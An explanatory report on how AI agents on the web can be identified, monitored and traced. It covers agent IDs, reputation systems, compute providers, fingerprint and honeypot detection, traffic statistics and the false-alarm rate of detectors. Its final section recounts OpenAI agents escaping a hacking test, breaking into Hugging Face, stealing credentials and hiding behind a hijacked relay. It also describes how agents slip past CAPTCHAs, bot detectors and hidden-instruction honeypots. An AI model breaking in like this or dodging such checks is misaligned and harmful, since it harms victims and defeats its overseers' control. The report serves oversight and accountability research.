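# Monitoring AI agents on the web: agent IDs, reputation systems and compute providers

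## Who stands behind an AI agent on the web, and who can see what it does?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions with little human supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a program that gives the model access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The program describes the situation to the model, the model returns a next step, and the program carries it out. This repeats until the task ends. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional software, which needs exact instructions. An agent also acts on outside parties, such as a flight-booking website, and can work from a vague request.

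In July 2026 Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, reported that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from people. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite that figure and a rise of over 1,700% in requests from AI agents. Much of the non-human traffic comes from older kinds of bot, such as search-engine crawlers, so the figure does not show how much comes from AI agents.

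A website often cannot detect that a request came from an AI agent, let alone identify whose agent it was. This matters because AI agents are not legal entities, so a court, a bank or a cheated customer has to find the person or company behind the agent. Sometimes there is more than one, since an employee, a manager and their employer may all bear some responsibility for what the agent did. Chan and colleagues want a link between an agent and those behind it that works like a car's licence plate, which leads the authorities to a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road.

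### The parties behind one errand

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. The traveller is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The company or person that runs the agent and offers it to users is the *operator* (called the "deployer" in some papers). If the traveller uses ChatGPT, the operator is OpenAI. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate computer in the cloud and keeps working after the traveller closes their laptop. The browser pauses when a site requires a login, and OpenAI has designed it to ask for confirmation before it books or pays.

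Every step of the errand requires a call to the underlying AI model, and the company that answers those calls is the *model provider*. OpenAI plays both roles here, but elsewhere they are often played by different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them relied on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most other companies that offer an agent are therefore customers of one of those three companies.

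The agent's program and the model both run on physical computers, which a *compute provider* supplies. It can be hard for outsiders to tell who the provider is. The software developer Simon Willison wondered whose machines ChatGPT's agent ran on. He found Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle and Google on OpenAI's list of cloud suppliers and concluded that it could be any of them (*ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, 2025).

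When an agent buys something, the seller is involved too. In November 2026 a writer tried the Cancún errand for Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*. Google's Gemini agent spent 21 minutes on Google Flights before it found a $767 fare. It then asked for the traveller's details, entered them in the form and stopped for permission to buy. Meta's Muse agent took three minutes and found a fare $138 lower. It offered to take payment through the processor Stripe, which keeps the card number away from the AI. Other bookings involve more companies. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes one where a start-up called Booked AI ran the agent, Travelport passed on the airline's offer, Basis Theory stored the card details, Mastercard checked the payment against what the customer had approved, and the airline took the money and processed the ticket.

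Airlines have different rules for AI agents that help book flights. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reported that United banned unauthorised outside agents from making bookings on 11 November 2026. Delta and Southwest let approved agents help if the traveller signs in to complete the purchase. Either policy works only if the airline can tell an agent's request from a customer's.

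### What reaches the website

When the agent's browser opens a page, it sends the airline's computers a request, which is a short message with labelled lines called *headers*. The airline also sees the request's *IP address*, a number that marks a point of connection to the internet, where the reply is sent. An IP address can usually be traced to a network, but not to a person. OpenAI publishes the addresses that some of its products use, and its *IP egress ranges* says that a match identifies traffic from a network OpenAI operates, "not a specific user or workspace".

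One of the headers is the *user-agent string*, a line of text that gives the names and versions of the browser and operating system. The sender can write anything there. In August 2025 Willison told ChatGPT's agent to visit a web page he had set up to record incoming requests. The agent's user-agent string described an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, so anyone relying on that string alone would have taken the visitor for a person. Another header, however, gave the operating system as Linux.

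The same request also carried a *digital signature*, which is much harder to fake. Signatures depend on a pair of keys, two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software uses the private key to compute a string of characters that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can check the fit, but nobody can feasibly produce the string without the private key. The check also fails if someone alters the signed part of the message in transit. Engineers at the ticket marketplace SeatGeek use this check to tell real requests by ChatGPT's agent from forgeries.

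In Willison's log, a further header pointed to chatgpt.com, where OpenAI publishes its public keys. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the same arrangement for the current cloud browser. An airline that checks a request against these keys can be confident that it came from OpenAI's agent, but it still does not know which of OpenAI's customers wanted the ticket. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and marks the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it.

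### What each party can see

The traces of the errand end up in at least six places.

| Party | What it can see of the booking | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (the traveller) | The instruction, the agent's questions, the ticket | Many of the steps in between, unless the operator displays them |
| Operator | The instruction, the pages the agent reads, the actions it takes | What the airline records and does at its end |
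| Model provider | The input and output of each model call, with its time and the customer account | What the agent then does on outside sites |
| Compute provider | The running program as a workload: who pays for it, what type it is, how much computing it uses | The instruction and the purpose of the work |
| Network companies | IP addresses, usually the name of the site, the timing and volume of traffic | The exact page and anything written on it |
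| The airline's website | The request: IP address, headers, any signature, passenger and payment details | The instruction, the model, and often the fact that an agent is involved |

The operator has the fullest record of what an agent does. According to OpenAI, its ChatGPT agent works from screenshots of the browser window, which stay in the user's conversation history, along with the chats and browsing history, until the user deletes them. OpenAI deliberately leaves some details out of this record. When the traveller logs in to the airline through the cloud browser's sign-in form, the username and password go straight to the remote browser, so the model never receives them and OpenAI does not store them.

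Someone watching the network sees less. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, recorded the connections of Anthropic's agent Claude Code while it fetched a page from example.com. The capture listed four destinations, including example.com itself and api.anthropic.com, the address used to reach Anthropic's models. An observer of those connections could guess that an AI agent was running, but could not read what it sent. *Understanding the Limitations of HTTPS* (2018) explains that the standard encryption of web traffic hides the exact page address but not the IP address or the site's name. Newer encryption can hide the name too. The IP address may then do little to identify the site, because many services now share the same servers, according to a draft by the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. What an observer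 can see also depends on where the agent runs. If it runs in OpenAI's cloud, the traveller's internet company sees a connection to ChatGPT but not the agent's connection to the airline.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that compute providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to determine how much computing a customer has used and whether it went into training a model or running one. This doesn't tell them what an agent did on the web, such as buying an airline ticket.

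Nobody needs to combine these records until an agent does harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's system with requests. The overloaded company has the requests and their arrival times, but nothing in them identifies the model provider or the account. The model provider has logs that lead to an account, but it cannot tell which of its many simultaneous sessions sent the requests. The paper uses the term "observability gap" for this situation, in which neither side can trace the agent from its own records and no standard procedure exists for combining them.

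They worry that agents may produce incidents faster than anyone can run investigations that cross several companies. They do not claim that agents are more anonymous than people. Human attackers leave the same scattered evidence, and investigators with legal powers can assemble it case by case. The worry about volume is plausible, but the support offered for it is indirect. It consists of the growth in reported software vulnerabilities and the consultancy Gartner's forecast of agent adoption, not a count of agent incidents that went untraced.

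A company that runs only its own agents on its own systems avoids most of the difficulty of monitoring them, since it owns all the logs. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts this with open networks, where agents with many different owners interact and no one can see all the activity.

### Visibility, and three ways to get it

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define *visibility* as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns why a model produced a particular output. With visibility, a website owner can refuse an agent or complain to its operator without knowing how the model works. The paper proposes three measures for obtaining this information.

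An *agent identifier* shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes which agent. It might be a header on a web request or a watermark in an image. Its designer has to decide which of the agent's outputs should carry it, who may read it, and whether it should identify the specific agent. The identifier can also link to further information, such as details about the agent's security or the people responsible for it.

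*Real-time monitoring* means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with software, since people could not keep up. The operator might hold back a purchase above a certain sum until the traveller approves it, much as a bank suspends a card when it suspects fraud. Businesses with secrets to protect may find this kind of monitoring easier to accept because no one has to keep the data. But it catches only what a program can immediately recognise as wrong, such as a breach of a clear rule.

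*Activity logs* record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. Afar gives the hypothetical example of an agent that buys a nonrefundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan (LAN) when the traveller wanted Los Angeles (LAX). No rule forbids flying to Lansing, so monitoring might let the purchase through, but a log would show where the mistake occurred. Other harms become apparent only after many decisions. If an agent screens job applicants with a slight bias, a company may need years of records to notice it, so logs may have to be kept after the agent itself is gone.

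Chan and colleagues start with operators because operators can already see what goes into the agent and what comes out. Operators can attach an identifier, watch the agent's actions and keep the log without anyone else's cooperation. The most capable models were also available only through companies that serve them to users, which made those companies a natural point of control. The Agent Index's finding about three model families suggests that this was still true at the end of 2025. But Chan and colleagues' term "deployer" also covers companies that serve only the model. As Chocron and colleagues stress, such a company sees the model calls but not what the agent does with the answers. The argument therefore applies in full only to the operator when the operator and model provider are separate firms.

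*Governing AI Agents* (2025) offers a reason for optimism, since developers can build agents that automatically keep detailed records of their own activities, which human agents do not do. But it concludes that visibility is still limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring.

Someone who downloads a model and runs an agent on their own or rented machines doesn't need an operator. In a blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan considers visibility much harder to obtain in that case. The paper of the same title suggests two substitutes. Compute providers could look into unusually large deployments, and websites could turn away agents that lack an identifier, though an agent that uses the ordinary web page as a human would may still get through. Both substitutes reduce privacy, as does the original scheme. When people delegate their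 errands to agents, a record of the agents' activity is close to a record of their own. Chan and colleagues therefore want the amount of data collected to depend on the risk of the activity.

### Three remedies and the questions they answer

An agent ID is meant to identify an AI agent and link it to a record about the agent and those responsible for it. Hadfield and colleagues want such IDs so that harm can be traced to a legal person. They want stricter requirements for more consequential actions, just as people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They describe the existing protocols and standards as early-stage.

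An ID by itself does not show whether its holder is honest. A reputation system collects reports of past conduct and shows them to people deciding whether to deal with someone. Online marketplaces have long relied on such records, which they back with the ability to suspend accounts, keep transaction histories and verify payment details. But *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that the identity an AI agent presents to the market need not stay tied to any accountable person or organisation. Without that tie, an owner may be able to abandon a bad record and start again under a new name.

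Agent IDs and reputation systems both depend on the agent presenting an identity, which the people most worth tracing have the least reason to provide. Oversight through compute providers can begin with the agent's host instead. Even an agent that declares nothing has one, because its program and model have to run on somebody's computers. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that compute providers keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. To use those powers against a particular agent, a provider would first have to work out which customer is running it.

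## Why are AI agents hard to recognise on the web?

All three remedies work better once someone has noticed that an agent is acting, but websites often don't notice. An *undeclared agent* is one that reaches a site without identifying itself as an agent, usually through an ordinary browser or a customer's login. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is hiding something, because companies built the current consumer agents to use websites as people do, clicking through pages and filling in forms. Their visits therefore look like people's visits.

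### Names that anyone can use

The simplest clue that a visitor is an AI agent is its user-agent string, but this may name an ordinary browser, as Willison found with ChatGPT's agent. Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over similar behaviour. According to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026), Amazon's core complaint is that Perplexity's agent browser, Comet, identifies itself to sites as standard Chrome.

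Other bots falsely identify themselves as AI agents. The security company Cequence studied traffic to its customers' sites between May and November 2026 and found bots using agents' names while searching for keys and configuration files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that these visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to about 1,450 a day in mid-October. Bots used 63% of the visits under the names of Perplexity's agents to look for secrets. Any bot can use those names, so this is not evidence against Perplexity. PPC Land reports that HUMAN, another security company, similarly found that many requests in the name of ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' systems.

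A site can check some names against the IP addresses that companies publish. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) gives official address lists for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main crawlers, but could not verify one for Google's Gemini Deep Research. A site also cannot use this method to check requests that Claude Code sends from a user's own device. With such a list, a site can catch a bot that falsely uses the name of OpenAI's crawler, but not an agent that uses Chrome's name, because Chrome's users can be at any address.

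### Agents that look like their customers

Some agents run inside the browser that the customer already uses. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, for example, is a browser extension that sends requests over the customer's own internet connection and can use the customer's *cookies*, the small files by which a site recognises a returning visitor. Its requests therefore look to the site like those of a returning customer on their usual computer. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that agents on a user's own machine were much harder to identify from their network traces than agents in the cloud.

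A cloud agent can be hard to recognise too if the customer gives it a password. Brent Maynard, who works on security strategy at the network company Akamai, describes an agent called Instinct that keeps a desktop running in the cloud and operates it with the user's stored credentials. The login is genuine, and nothing in the request shows whether the customer or the agent made it. If money leaves an account, the bank may not be able to tell whether the customer asked for the transfer. Several US banks have responded by restricting outside agents.

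Maynard puts Meta's Muse in the same group. Meta says Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to the sites it visits, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. But HUMAN wrote in its monthly report on agent traffic that it had verified Muse partly by checking digital signatures, so at least some of Muse's requests identify it.

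### Customers who look like one agent

Sites used to link each customer to a device, a browser and an IP address, and to trust that combination more as its history grew. A cloud agent removes these differences between customers, because all their visits come from the operator's machines. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome examined a sample of Muse's traffic and found that 99.3% of the requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. Such an address is a good sign of software, but it does not distinguish one customer from another.

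Cloudflare explains the difficulty using an imaginary personal assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. In the version given in Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords. The bank deals only with Ezra, so its only defence is to ban Ezra, which also cuts off the other three clients. A shop has a similar problem with a disputed purchase, because it cannot prove which client authorised it.

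Even an agent's IP address does not always hint that a visit is automated. Two of the cloud agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested each reached the test sites through more than 30 networks, and a commercial address-checking service classed only 1 or 2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses.

### Copies, and changes in the middle of a task

An agent can start other agents to do parts of its work, which Chan and colleagues call *sub-agents* in *Visibility into AI Agents*. It might call copies of itself through a model provider's interface, or set up a more specialised and efficient helper. Suppose the traveller's agent starts ten copies to check ten departure dates. If each opens a fresh browser without cookies, the airline sees ten new visitors who each look at one page and never return. Some popular agent programs start every session in a fresh browser without cookies by default.

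If an agent splits an errand among ten copies of itself, anyone who wants to stop the errand has to find all ten. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A site might slow down one busy visitor or complain to its operator, but ten brief visits give it little reason to do either, and the copies no longer exist by the time anyone investigates.

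The agent may also move to another computer before it finishes. OpenAI's personal agent Dots signs its requests when it works in the cloud. According to Maynard, it stops identifying itself when it switches to the customer's own computer, which OpenAI advises customers to try if a website blocks the cloud browser. The airline could therefore see a signed visit from OpenAI's servers followed by an ordinary visit from a home connection, with nothing to show that both belong to the same errand.

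A change of model, or of the program around it, can also make an agent unrecognisable. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases, to identify which of 14 models was driving an agent from its clicks, scrolling and timing alone. Each model carried out up to 1,050 search and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same browser program. They scored the classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. It scored 0.96 on the easiest model to identify and 0.45 on the hardest, against about 0.07 for guessing. But it did little better than guessing on agents that used a different browser program. Training on both programs brought the average back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

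The result from Lugoloobi and colleagues suggests that a site that has learned to recognise an agent by its habits may have to start again after an update, although they did not switch models or programs in the middle of a session.

### Agents without an operator

If an agent runs on a downloaded model, there may be no operator or model provider with records of it, so an investigator has to rely on what the agent did to its target. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found that an attacker was using a DeepSeek model and a program called Hermes Agent only because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed. Even then, the model's name did not identify the attacker. DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download, so the attacker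 may not have had an account with the company.

### How much traffic comes from agents?

A *bot* is any program that sends web requests automatically. Bots include AI agents, search-engine crawlers, and programs that copy prices or guess passwords. News reports often confuse AI agents with other bots. Cloudflare's chief executive announced in June 2026 that people now made only 42.6% of requests. The other 57.4% came from bots of every kind, but SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed all of it to AI agents.

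It had also counted only requests for web pages, as Digital Applied (2026) explains. Bots made 35.5% of all requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?*. A gap like this is expected because a person's browser also loads the images and scripts on each page, which many crawlers skip. The security company Thales put bots at 53% of traffic in 2025, a figure that covers the traffic its own systems observed, as Business News This Week's *Are AI Bots Visiting Your Website More Than Humans* notes.

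The best current figure for agents alone is far smaller. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) covers 9.8 million visitors that the detection service Telltale Bot observed in the 30 days to 28 November 2026. AI agents made up 0.2% of them and bots 44%. Of the visitors that weren't bots, about one in 300 was an agent. Packer counted only assistants, such as Muse, that were using a full browser on someone's behalf.

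Telltale Bot is Packer's own product, has a few dozen customers and probably attracts sites that already have trouble with bots. But data from Clarity, Microsoft's service for website statistics, show a similar pattern. Microsoft found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 sites over a few weeks, which Packer calculates is fewer than one per site per day.

The true share could be higher, because a detection service misses agents it doesn't recognise and may count them as people. An executive at HUMAN put the share ten times as high, at about 2% of the traffic the company saw (MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*). That was a round number from an interview about 2025 data, and Packer gives much more detail about where the 0.2% comes from.

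Measurements of AI agent traffic depend heavily on what is counted as an agent. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but two of Meta's crawlers sent half of them. Browsers controlled by agents sent 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of the "AI agent" requests in an average month. Fortune (2026) reports that HUMAN found traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, while crawlers collecting training data still made up 67.5% of all AI-driven traffic.

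Agents' share of traffic is small, but their traffic is growing. DataDome's September figure for agent-controlled browsers was nearly five times its August figure. HUMAN, which leaves crawlers out of its monthly count, saw about eight times as many agent requests in October as in August. Agents also matter to a shop out of proportion to their numbers, because someone has usually sent them to do a task. A quarter of the agent sessions in Microsoft's sample reached a checkout. HUMAN found that only 1.9% of agent requests in October went to checkout and payment pages, but one session can contain dozens of requests.

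### What sites look for

Most sites do little to detect automated visitors of any kind. DataDome sent ten test bots to 21,491 popular sites; 65.3% let all ten through, and only 2.4% had full protection (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells bot protection, so it has an interest in the result.

The best-known defence is the *CAPTCHA*, a test that should be easy for people and hard for programs. In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues put CAPTCHAs and other common defences on nine test sites, then sent six AI agents and six older tools to them. Some of the agents got past every defence. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents against Cloudflare's free blocking tools, which fully blocked only Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of known bots, so the tools probably recognised it because it had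 identified itself.

Biometric Update points out that even a CAPTCHA that keeps programs out proves only that a person was present at one moment. A customer could solve it and then let an agent carry on.

Researchers have had more success with *browser fingerprints*. A web page can collect details from the visitor's browser, such as the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, and the combination is often distinctive. Cloud agents tend to stand out because an operator runs many copies on the same unusual kind of machine. Fayolle and colleagues collected such details from 1,383 visits, along with the IP address and the opening message of each encrypted connection, which varies with the visitor's software. They trained a classifier to identify which tool made each visit, or whether a person did.

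The IP address alone gave the right answer 60% of the time, and the opening message alone 45%. Browser details raised this to 93%, and combining all the information raised it to 99%. Modes that were supposed to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. But the researchers made all the human visits themselves, on the same two laptops that ran the local agents. The experiment shows that these tools leave different traces on those laptops, but not how well the method would work on the variety of computers that visit a real site.

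Wang and colleagues used more people and also looked at behaviour. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a test site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They also had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. A classifier using only browser fingerprints had an F1 score of 0.82. Three of the agents shared fingerprints when they ran on the same computer, so the classifier confused them with each other. The study did not test whether the classifier could tell a student from an agent running on that student's computer, as a shop would need to do when a customer uses an agent in a browser extension.

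Typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave an almost perfect score of 0.999. People typed slowly and irregularly and moved the pointer along a continuous path. The agents pasted text or typed it at machine speed, and their pointers jumped straight to the next button.

These habits depended heavily on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioural classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may overstate how well the method works, because the agents used the same few test environments for every task.

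Observing behaviour also takes time. The behavioural classifier needed about three minutes to reach its best score, and most agents had finished the task by then. With browser fingerprints added, one minute was enough. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy in a smaller experiment with six agents, each run 30 times, and 30 human participants. Its classifier made no mistakes when it could use the whole visit, but after three requests its F1 score was only a little over 0.6. For privacy reasons, all the participants used the researchers' laptop, which made their network traffic look more alike than it would on a real site. Kang and colleagues did not test newer versions of the agents and expect the classifier to get worse as agents change.

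Another approach is to plant something that only a program would find or respond to. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends that online survey researchers include decoy questions that people cannot see but an agent reading the page's code might answer. It warns that most advanced agents already filter out suspicious fields.

Security researchers build decoy services, known as *honeypots*, for agents that attack, such as the one that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The first honeypots for AI agents, in 2024, used hidden instructions to trick an agent into revealing itself, but developers now train models to ignore these. Pasquini and colleagues instead built decoys that require an agent to provide information before it gets access. For example, an agent might have to write a short record of the change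 it is making before it can get a set of passwords. Differences in how models word these records help to identify them.

Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of 15 models an agent was using about 90% of the time. In a separate test with four of the programs that run agents, they were right 92% of the time. The agents' writing still helped identify the model when they were told to give a false model name. From a match, the defender can learn which software is attacking, but not who is running it. The method also doesn't work if the agent never interacts with the decoy, and an agent that is only buying a plane ticket has no reason to.

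### When most of the flagged visitors are people

A detector can classify nearly every visitor correctly and still produce mostly false alarms, because people far outnumber agents. In an invented example, an airline's site receives 10,000 sessions, 2% of them from undeclared agents and the rest from people. Its detector catches 95% of the agents but also flags 2% of the people. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with Packer's share of one agent in 300.

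| | 2% are agents | 1 in 300 is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 200 | 33 |
| People | 9,800 | 9,967 |
| Agents flagged | 190 | about 32 |
| People flagged | 196 | about 199 |
| People as a share of all those flagged | 51% | 86% |

About half of the flagged sessions belong to people in the first case, but six out of seven do in the second, with the same detector. To bring the share back to half, the airline would need a detector that flags only about 0.3% of people.

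None of these studies is large enough to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.3%. If a detector makes no errors in n trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Kang and colleagues reported no errors with 30 participants, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. Wang and colleagues' best classifier also made no errors, but they tested it on only about 110 human sessions, so its rate could be nearly 3%. Demonstrating a rate of 0.3% would take about 1,000 human sessions without a false alarm. Those sessions would have to come from a wide range of people, because undergraduates may not move through a page like someone who uses a screen reader or lets a password manager fill in the form.

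The harm from a false alarm depends on what the airline does next. If it asks flagged visitors to confirm the booking by email, 196 people lose a minute each. If it cancels their bookings, it turns away more paying customers than agents, and some of those agents were buying tickets on behalf of customers.

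## How was the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 traced?

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got into its internal systems, took credentials (passwords and access keys) and copied private code. The agents had escaped from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke in to find the answers. Many agents used a shared message board to coordinate the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), although most press reports describe a single agent.

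Within days, Hugging Face knew much of what the agents had done, but not who owned them. It could have learned who owned them from OpenAI's records, but OpenAI didn't know about the attack. The two companies combined what they knew on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, partly by luck.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company's investigators used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. They worked out which credentials the attacker had touched and concluded that the attacker was an autonomous agent, which seemed to run on a program made for security research. They did not know which model the agent used, but they considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a downloadable model without restrictions. Neither was right,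 because OpenAI itself had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test.

The company reported the incident to law enforcement, but its announcement named no suspect. The attacker's behaviour revealed something about its software but nothing about its owner, as in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments with decoys.

Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions. Much of the detail came from logs that the agents left on a computer that Hugging Face did not own, which they were using as a base. The investigators retrieved these logs while shutting the attacker out, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs to reconstruct the actions.

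The outside computer also helped hide where the agents came from. When someone works through a relay, the target sees the relay's IP address instead of the sender's.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI ran the test, the agents and the models, and its monitoring detected signs of trouble before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual activity inside the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

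On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. Each company now had part of the evidence, but neither had a reason to compare records.

OpenAI's investigation began separately when its security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about unusual use of internal accounts. Staff linked the alert to the hacking test and began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. Nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face.

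The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to *rotate* the credentials, which means replacing them so that stolen copies stop working. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them because its own investigators had found that the attacker had taken them.

Access keys are usually long, random strings, so two unrelated attackers were very unlikely to have taken the same ones. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had found two further matches, the same storage account and the *hostname*, or network name, of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

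Hugging Face's evidence therefore included a hostname that pointed to OpenAI, though OpenAI gives no date for when Hugging Face noticed it. The hostname alone was weak evidence, because a company's hostname in an attacker's files could equally mean that the company was another victim. It became persuasive once OpenAI had independently found the same credentials and account.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day. Once the two sets of records were joined, OpenAI could say much more about who did what. In one step, for example, an agent running GPT-5.6 used a stolen credential to read ten rows of a protected dataset. Identifying all the models took longer. OpenAI (2026) first blamed a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us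 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) recounts an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left open whether other models were involved. The August report concluded that there were two.

### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face dates the attack to 9–13 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. The dates differ mainly because Hugging Face includes the time the agents spent on the outside computer before they got into its own systems.

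The companies' start times on the first day also differ. The first action Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The first command OpenAI confirmed on the outside computer was six hours later, at 08:30. The companies may be counting different things, since most of the actions in Hugging Face's total were failed attempts.

Sources also differ by a day on when OpenAI first got in touch. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's written report gives 17 July and is probably the better source, because it treats the announcement and the contact as separate events on consecutive days.

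The more serious dispute was over whether OpenAI had noticed the attack before outsiders dealt with it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI replied that the reporting, which came from Reuters, contained inaccuracies, but did not identify them. The dates OpenAI published in August support the sources' order of events. The last recorded action was on 13 July, Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, and the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July.

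### Modal and the other accounts

The outside computer was on the network of Modal Labs, a compute provider in New York. A Modal customer was running a service there that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The agents took control of the customer's rented space and used it to relay their requests. In Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, says the agents exploited the customer's code and did not break into Modal's platform. Hugging Face edited its account to make the same point.

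Modal's part in the attack shows that tracing an agent to its host may not reveal who is running it. Modal could presumably look up who was paying for the computer, but that would have led an investigator to the customer with the open service, who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. The computer was still valuable because it held the agents' logs. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's infrastructure.

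On 28 July, 15 days after the attack ended, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts at four services during the attack. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read information from the other two. OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners. It did not name the services, but a source told Reuters that Modal was one of them.

The agents had broken into accounts using credentials already exposed on the internet, so their logins looked genuine. The account owners could have found unfamiliar activity in their records, but would have had no obvious way to connect it to OpenAI.

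During the attack, a security firm's monitoring service found some of the evidence in two public file stores that the agents were using on Hugging Face. The service retrieved 510 files, including the agents' tools and stolen data, according to the firm's account in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The files covered less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign.

In September another group of outsiders found traces that pointed more directly to OpenAI. Three of them worked at a start-up called Parse and had learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the group then searched public records of scanned web addresses and found links that each held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. One chain of links contained a program for exploring Hugging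 Face's internal network, and another mentioned OpenAI's internal server. The group eventually decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code.

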